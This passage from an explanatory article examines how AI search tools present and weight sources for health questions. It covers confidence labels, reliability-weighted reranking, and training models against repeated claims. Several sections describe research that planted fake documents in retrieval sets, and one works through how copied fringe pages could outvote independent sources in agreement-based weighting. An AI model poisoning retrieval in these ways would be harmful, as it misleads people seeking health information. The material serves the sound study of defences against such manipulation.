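Designers have tried to restore some of the missing cues with labels. Warren and colleagues tested several labels on 5,151 American adults, who each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it appeared with no label, with icons for its sources, with a high or low confidence rating, or with source icons and a sentence on how much the sources agreed.

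| Answers compared | Average perceived accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---:|
| Marked high confidence | 3.77 |
| Marked low confidence | 3.62 |
| Actually correct | 3.77 |
| Actually wrong | 3.62 |

The researchers assigned the confidence ratings without regard to whether the answers were correct, yet the ratings influenced people as much as correctness did. A high rating made wrong answers more believable by about as much as it did right ones, so such a label can help readers only if the system's confidence is usually justified. A model might be very confident about melatonin only because it has read six copies of the Alliance's article.

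Source icons had little effect. Answers with them had the highest average rating for perceived accuracy, 3.79, but the differences from the other displays could have been due to chance. Participants saw screenshots and could not open the sources, so the experiment tested the effect of how sources look rather than what people learn from them. Once participants found out whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer affected their trust.

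In interviews, people disagreed about what a confidence rating means. Some thought 85% meant the answer had an 85% chance of being correct, and others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate. One thought 100% would mean the answer matched its source exactly. By that definition, a summary that copied the Alliance word for word would be rated 100%.

Aral and colleagues recommend highlighting the AI's confidence and putting badges on contested claims, citing earlier research that such signals reduce over-reliance without slowing people down. But in Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting reduced trust even when it marked confident passages as well as doubtful ones. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Trusting everything less would protect the parent from the Alliance's claim,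 but it would also weaken the effect of the health agency's advice.

The closest Warren and colleagues' experiment came to testing a contested-claim badge was a sentence in the low-confidence answer about the drug, warning that "not all the sources I checked agree". They report its effect only as part of an average for all the low-confidence labels, which lowered perceived accuracy by 0.15 points. A badge reading only "disputed" would also risk false balance, because it could apply equally to the agency's statement and the Alliance's.

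Showing people the evidence may work better than rating it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied clickable sources in a large experiment. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, people who checked the sources were better at telling when to rely on an answer, though some still relied on wrong answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for asking questions about research papers, which sets out the evidence claim by claim. In a test with 26 people, it moderately reduced trust in the model (by 0.44 standard deviations) but barely changed how much they relied on the model's text. One reason may be lack of time, since they had to learn a new interface while completing a writing task.

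Warren and colleagues' interviewees liked seeing an excerpt from the source next to the claim because it saved them from opening the page. The usefulness of an excerpt from the Alliance's article would depend heavily on which passage the system chose. The parent would learn most of what they need to know from "We are parents fighting the telecoms industry, NOT scientists". But a system that chose the passage closest to the claim would show the sentence about melatonin again.

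## Methods for weighting sources by reliability

A parent who doesn't notice the source of the melatonin claim can't discount it, but the search system could. Source weighting gives documents more or less influence on an answer according to the estimated reliability of their source. A system can do this when it ranks pages, when it compares their claims, or while the model generates the answer. In every case, the result depends on where the reliability estimate comes from.

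### Ranking pages before the model reads them

Search engines weighted sources long before they wrote summaries. PageRank, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed at Stanford University in the 1990s, treats a link to a page as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves. The score of a page p is:

PR(p) = (1 − d) / N + d × Σ PR(q) / L(q)

N is the number of pages, the sum covers every page q that links to p, L(q) is the number of links on q, and d is usually 0.85. A page with five links therefore passes 17% of its score to each page it links to. The formula doesn't distinguish praise from criticism, so a newspaper that links to the Quiet Air Alliance to debunk it raises the Alliance's score, as do links from fellow campaigners.

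TrustRank, which researchers at Stanford and Yahoo proposed in 2004, starts from a small set of sites that people have checked by hand. Trust flows from those sites along links and weakens at each step. This works well against networks of spam sites, because reputable sites seldom link to them. But an honest new site that nobody has linked to yet gets no more trust than a spam site.

Knowledge-Based Trust, a 2015 proposal from researchers at Google, rates sites by the accuracy of their facts rather than by links. Software extracts simple facts from each site, such as a person's nationality, and estimates how many are true, partly by comparing sites with one another. An accurate site can score well even if few others link to it. This works less well for the parent's question, because many correct but trivial facts can hide an important error. If the Alliance lists the correct frequencies of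 40 routers and makes one false claim about melatonin, about 98% of its facts are right.

Google also pays people to rate samples of its search results. They follow published guidelines for judging a page's experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, which set a higher standard for subjects that can affect someone's health, money or safety. Google uses the ratings to test whether changes to its ranking systems improve the results, not to move individual pages up or down. Seo and colleagues drew on Google's category of high-stakes subjects when they rated the sources that ten AI models cited. For most of the models, the share of citations to unsuitable sources was nearly twice as high in those subjects as in others.

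Many retrieval systems for language models rank passages only by similarity, a measure of how closely a passage's meaning matches the question. A simple way to add reliability is to mix the two:

score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × reliability

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much reliability counts. These are invented values for the parent's question:

| Page | Similarity | Reliability | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.4 | Score, λ = 0.6 |
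|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Health agency on radio waves and sleep | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Quiet Air Alliance | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Paint shop | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Health agency on sunburn | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

When λ is 0, the Alliance ranks first because its wording is closest to the parent's. The Alliance leads by 0.30 in similarity and the agency's page on sleep leads by 0.80 in reliability, so the agency's page overtakes the Alliance once λ exceeds 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.80), or about 0.27.

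Now suppose the agency never wrote its page on sleep, so the table loses its top row. At λ = 0.4 the Alliance ranks first again. At λ = 0.6 the top result is a trustworthy page about sunburn, which doesn't answer the parent's question. A system could set minimums for both similarity and reliability, and write no summary if no page meets both.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a form of reranking that multiplies similarity scores by a fixed weight for each type of source. Peer-reviewed papers get 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, organisations' reports 0.70, blogs 0.50, user-generated posts 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30. The researchers chose these weights by judgment.

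The label a system gives a source can change the ranking. If the system labels the Alliance's article a blog post, the article scores 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 and falls below the agency's page on sleep, which scores 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. If the system labels it an organisation's report, it scores 0.63 and stays first.

The test used 120 health documents and ten queries. Weighting raised the average number of relevant documents in the top five from 2.4 to 3.6. "Relevant" meant on the right topic, so this doesn't show that the results became more accurate. The researchers had also planted ten documents with false medical claims, which are more relevant to the question of fringe sources. Across the ten queries, these filled 16 of the 50 top-five places without weighting and 14 with it. Their number fell for four queries but rose for two, possibly because weighting can let a planted post displace an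 honest document with an even lower weight.

This result is weak because every planted document carried one of two low-weight labels, AI-generated or user-generated. Documents with falsely upgraded labels were harder to suppress. The choice of weights also mattered. On four of the queries, the standard range of weights raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 50% to 80%, while a narrow range raised it only to 55%.

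A system can also adjust its weights using feedback. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a design that updates each source's reliability score from user feedback and uses the score in reranking. It scores usefulness separately because models sometimes answer without using the documents they retrieve, and a source shouldn't be marked down for an answer it didn't influence. However, users of a health summary are poor judges of its accuracy, and the Alliance's members could rate its pages favorably.

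### Estimating reliability from agreement

Rating sources by hand is slow, so some methods infer reliability from how often sources agree. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes one called RA-RAG. It turns statements in the documents into test questions, such as "What causes COVID-19?", and has a language model answer each question separately from each source. If a source has nothing relevant, or its documents don't support the model's answer, the answer becomes "I don't know". RA-RAG treats answers with the same meaning as identical.

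Every source i starts with a weight vᵢ of 1, and the system then repeats two steps until the weights settle. First, it adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Then it recalculates the weights from how often each source agreed with the winners:

wᵢ = questions on which source i gave the winning answer / questions source i answered

vᵢ = N × wᵢ − 1

N is the number of sources. A source that agrees with the winner only one time in N gets no weight at all.

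One question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would return. Of six sources, three had no answer, two gave November 2018 and one gave November 2017. An unweighted vote would pick 2018. But RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two sources that gave 2018 at 0.26 and 0.32, and of the one that gave 2017 at 0.89. The formula therefore gives 2018 a total weight of 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 and 2017, the correct answer, a weight of 4.34.

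Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on artificial sources with known error rates, built from three standard sets of questions. It consistently beat ordinary retrieval and plain voting. In one test with nine sources, plain voting did much worse once more than four of them were mostly false, while RA-RAG stayed accurate. With 1,000 sources, using only the four most reliable ones that had an answer cut the text RA-RAG processed by 99.1% and lowered its accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

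The estimation step was also tried on two politicians and a breaking-news account on X, and their claims were checked using Google News.

| Source | Claims | Share actually true | Estimated share | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Politician A | 388 | 16.5% | 17.5% | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 60.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% |
| Account on X | 244 | 73.8% | 66.0% | 79.5% |

The estimates are close, but the last figure is less impressive than it looks, because calling every post on the X account true would have been right 73.8% of the time. Claims by well-known politicians are also easy to check, because news sites have often already fact-checked them. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well on specialised subjects, where there are few other sources to compare. Most data voids involve subjects of this kind.

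Copied pages are a more serious problem, because the method treats agreement as evidence of reliability. Suppose the system compares eight sites' answers to 20 questions. Five of the sites republish the Alliance's articles, and the other three are independent research bodies. All eight agree on ten of the questions, such as what frequency a router uses. On each of the other ten, the five copies give one answer and the research bodies give another.

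In the first round, the five copies of one group's articles outvote the three research bodies by five to three on every disputed question. The system then scores the copies as right on all 20 questions and the research bodies as right on ten. Each copy gets a weight of 8 × 1 − 1 = 7, and each research body gets 8 × 0.5 − 1 = 3. In the second round, these weights widen the copies' lead to 35 to 9.

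If the system had recognised the five sites as one source, the research bodies would have won the first round by 3 votes to 1 and the second by 9 to 1. The method therefore needs a reliable way to find copies. In Hwang and colleagues' main experiments, the unreliable sources made their errors separately, so they may often have contradicted one another, which copies never do. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a related assumption, that credible documents tend to be close in meaning to other credible documents. Six near-identical pages would probably do well on that measure too.

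Schuster and colleagues note that removing duplicates would not be trivial in a real system, and that it would be wrong to do it without regard to the source. For example, if a newspaper and an anonymous account carry the same text, the system should not keep the anonymous copy and discard the newspaper's.

### Changing how the model uses its sources

A correct reliability rating does little good if the model doesn't use it. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary models made limited use of credibility labels placed in front of documents. The researchers therefore trained models to use the labels, an approach they call credibility-aware generation. They prepared about 15,000 training examples, each with documents labelled high, medium or low, and had GPT-3.5 write explanations of the correct answers that referred to the labels. They then trained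 the models to produce those explanations.

In training, the labels reflected how well each document matched the question. For testing, Pan and colleagues combined that relevance R with the document's age T and the reliability S of its source, using 3 for high, 2 for medium and 1 for low:

credibility = min( max(R − floor(T / threshold), 1), S )

The lowest factor sets the label, so a closely matching page from an unreliable site gets a low label. The formula can also give good pages low labels. If the threshold is two years and the agency's page is a perfect match but five years old, its label falls to max(3 − 2, 1) = 1, the same as the Alliance's, even if the science hasn't changed.

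ChatGPT answered 23.1% of 480 multiple-choice news questions correctly when given unlabelled articles, between half and three-quarters of which were fake. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. Adding reliability labels to the articles raised ChatGPT's score to 40.8%. With the same labels, the small model Mistral 7B scored 31.5% without training and 61.3% after being trained to use them. But the researchers knew which articles were fake and labelled them accordingly, so the test shows that a model can learn to follow correct labels, and it would presumably follow wrong ones too.

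Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, get a similar effect without retraining, by changing the model's attention. Attention is the mechanism that sets how strongly each word in the input affects the next word of the answer. It runs in many parallel units called heads, and Llama 3 8B has 1,024 of them. To find out which heads matter, the researchers gave the model a question with one false document among several good ones and recorded the probability of the wrong answer. They then reduced one head's attention to the false document and measured how far that probability fell. CrAM modifies only the heads with the largest effects. In those heads, it multiplies the attention on each document by a normalised credibility score:

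normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

With four good documents, Llama 3 8B answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly. Adding one fake article cut this to 36.8%, below the 55.7% it scored with no documents at all. CrAM raised the score to 64.4% when the researchers supplied ideal scores for the documents, and to 62.2% when GPT-3.5 scored them. Discarding the documents that GPT-3.5 scored poorly instead gave 57.7%. Some of the fake articles may have made the test easier by denying the right answer and so revealing it, as in a claim that the first Nobel Prize in Physics went "not" to Röntgen but to Einstein.

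CrAM's normalisation step makes each document's weight depend on the other documents' scores. Scores of 8, 9 and 10 become 0, 0.5 and 1, so the affected heads give no attention to a good page because it is the worst of three. Scores of 1, 1 and 2 become 0, 0 and 1, so in a data void the least bad fringe page would get full attention. CrAM also requires access to the model's internal workings, so a company that only rents a model from another can't use it.

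Both methods weight whole documents. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, weight single claims. Their system splits each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "electrosmog; lowers; melatonin". A language model considers whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them is real, then scores the statement from 0 to 10. The system combines that credibility score with similarity:

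reliability = α × similarity + (1 − α) × credibility

It then builds chains of high-scoring statements and answers from those. The researchers tried different values of α on questions they had set aside for tuning, and performance was most balanced at 0.4. (The formula adds a score of up to 10 to a similarity of at most 1, so unless the software rescales one of them, credibility counts for much more than 60%.)

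Jiang and colleagues also tested the other methods on questions that need facts from more than one document. Using Llama 3 8B, ordinary retrieval answered 49.9% of one set of 1,000 questions correctly, and 19.3% after the researchers added one fake document per question. The methods then recovered some of that loss:

| Method, with one fake document per question | Correct with ideal scores | Correct with scores from a model |
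|---|---:|---:|
| Scores shown in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| Low-scoring documents discarded | – | 38.6% |
| CrAM | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| ReliableRAG | 53.4% | 40.3% |

For the "ideal" scores, the researchers gave every genuine document 10 and every fake 1, which told the system which documents were fake. Without those scores, ReliableRAG lost 13.1 points, far more than the 1.7 points by which it had beaten discarding suspicious documents. (Its lead was larger on the other two sets of questions, at 6.5 and 4.2 points.) CrAM did worse than discarding, the reverse of Deng and colleagues' result. Much of the research has focused on how to use credibility scores, but in this test the quality of the scores mattered more than how they were used.

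Scoring each claim lets a system keep the accurate parts of a doubtful page and drop the rest. The scores come from a language model, which relies on what it learned in training. It can easily reject a claim that Einstein won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, but it has much less information for judging a new claim, such as a made-up report that a Danish pilot had died in Ukraine.

#### Training against repetition

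Schuster and colleagues addressed a narrower fault, that models follow a claim more readily if it appears twice. They made two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. One, the teacher, stayed fixed. They trained the other, the student, on 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables to give the same answers as the teacher, even if one of the tables appeared twice. Training minimised:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

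D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The teacher always saw the tables without repetition. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's, and the second penalises any change that repetition causes.

The researchers gave the student model an added instruction to consider credibility and tested it on source types that had not appeared in training. When they set a government source against a repeated claim with no source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the repeated claim came from a social media account, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The model no longer switched to the account, but it favoured the government source by only about 2 points.

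This is a good result for such a small model, but the repeated tables were exact copies, whereas fringe sites often reword what they republish. Schuster and colleagues say they don't know whether the method works in more realistic settings. The training also preserves the model's earlier preferences, including any for official-sounding names.

### A curated collection or the open web

A service can search only pages that people have approved, instead of weighting pages from the whole web. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. They studied Evrópuvefur, a state-funded but independent service at the University of Iceland. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert-written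 articles and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs assessed 449 of the answers.

| | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evaluations that found the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Publishable with minor edits, if the question was answered | 87% | 72% |

Reviewers could flag a curated article only for being out of date, and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant, so the two rates in the middle row are not directly comparable. Even so, 35% is high for a public service. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness. Most of these flags reflected one person's judgment, because few answers had a second reviewer.

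The curated articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and missed much of the current debate. When they did not cover a question, the model's answer usually stated this. The evaluation counted such answers as failures, although a careful librarian would do the same. A parent using a similar service for health questions might get a sound answer about Wi-Fi and sleep, but learn only that the service has no information about a rumour that started last week.

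An editor who checked only the prose of the web answers would have missed many bad sources. Answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as the others, and the difference in how well they read could have been due to chance.

The web version already had instructions to prefer a list of trusted sites and avoid blogs and partisan pages. When the researchers reran the questions with and without the list, 21% of citations went to listed sites with it and 12% without it. An unlisted site isn't necessarily a bad one, but an instruction is a weak form of source weighting if about four in five citations still go to unlisted sites. A firm restriction in the search software would work better but would leave more questions unanswered. For their own service, Einarsson and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the web version can fall back on the expert articles.

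### Objections to rating sources

Whoever chooses the ratings gains power over what everyone else reads. Einarsson and colleagues raise this objection to lists of approved sites, particularly when a public body keeps them. They also admit that their reviewers might seem to favour the EU. Unweighted ranking isn't neutral either, which partly answers the objection. Ranking by similarity favours whoever writes most like the searcher, which in the parent's case is the Alliance. An organisation separate from the search company could publish its ratings and reasons so that others could challenge them.

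Experts can also agree closely on general standards. Seo and colleagues asked panels of ten specialists to rate how suitable each type of publication was for each subject, and agreement was very high, with a typical coefficient of 0.958, where 1 is perfect. That supports rules such as preferring official guidance to a personal blog for medical questions, but it doesn't settle how to rate a particular institute or newspaper, which is what most real disputes are about.

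Sites without a rating need some default value, and each choice has a cost. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's weights put an unknown source, at 0.35, below a blog. A small patients' charity or a new local newspaper would start with a handicap it had done nothing to earn. A high default would instead reward anyone who registers a new domain. One standard statistical remedy is to start near the average and move away from it as evidence accumulates:

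estimate = (k × average + correct claims) / (k + claims checked)

If the average reliability score is 0.5 and that average is given the weight of ten checked claims (k = 10), a new site starts at 0.5. After ten checked claims, all correct, its score rises to (5 + 10) / 20 = 0.75. This method requires people to check the claims, and they are unlikely to start with the smallest sites.

Respected institutions can be wrong. In March 2020 the World Health Organization stated that COVID-19 was not airborne, a position it later changed. A system that always followed the highest-rated source would have repeated the error and hidden the work of scientists who disagreed. Schuster and colleagues add that outside interests can lobby or capture institutions. These problems are a strong argument against letting a rating alone exclude a source, but a weaker one against treating the rating as a probability,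 because several independent, contradictory studies should still outweigh a source that is right 95% of the time. The studies can only do so if they remain among the results, so reducing a source's weight is usually safer than excluding it.

Ratings can also exclude people whom institutions have overlooked. Schuster and colleagues, who regard trust in institutions as generally good, warn that members of marginalised groups may sometimes be more credible than the official view. For example, patients often notice a drug's side effects before any agency records them. A summary could report what people experienced as their own account and rely on specialists to explain the cause. The Alliance's parents are the best source on how their children slept last winter, but their 14 diaries can't show that radio waves were responsible.

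A site's rating can also be unfair to its best pages. Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, received eight flags in Einarsson and colleagues' study, but every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece by a member of the public. Rating the opinion section separately would solve this case. ReliableRAG goes further and rates each claim, but a new claim has no record to judge it by, unlike a site that has made thousands of claims. A sensible system would probably combine the two by starting with the site's rating and adjusting it for the page.

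### Weighting in deployed products

Companies have published little about how much weight their AI search products give to a source's reliability. Google says that its core ranking systems find the pages for its AI answers, so those systems' assessment of a site should affect which pages the model receives. Google has not published how, or whether, its model then weights those pages against one another. AI companies can buy data from raters such as NewsGuard. Some products can also exclude a list of sites, although this hardly changed Claude's answers in a test by the Global Disinformation Index.

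Outsiders have to infer the rest from the citations. Seo and colleagues found that 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality between models was associated with the company that provided them, and that models sharing a search engine cited similar types of source. For example, GPT-5 drew 41.8% of its citations from official institutions, while Claude Haiku drew 31.8% from blogs and social media. They conclude that the search stage matters more than the model's ability. That is plausible, but a company's models also share their training, and a comparison of ten models from five companies can't fully separate the effects of training and search.

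A company's choice of sources may not be stable. In the Icelandic study, Gemini never cited RÚV, the national broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source, in 287 web answers. Gemini cited RÚV 50 times when the researchers ran the same questions through the same model and search tool a few days apart, with nearly the same prompt but a different citation format.
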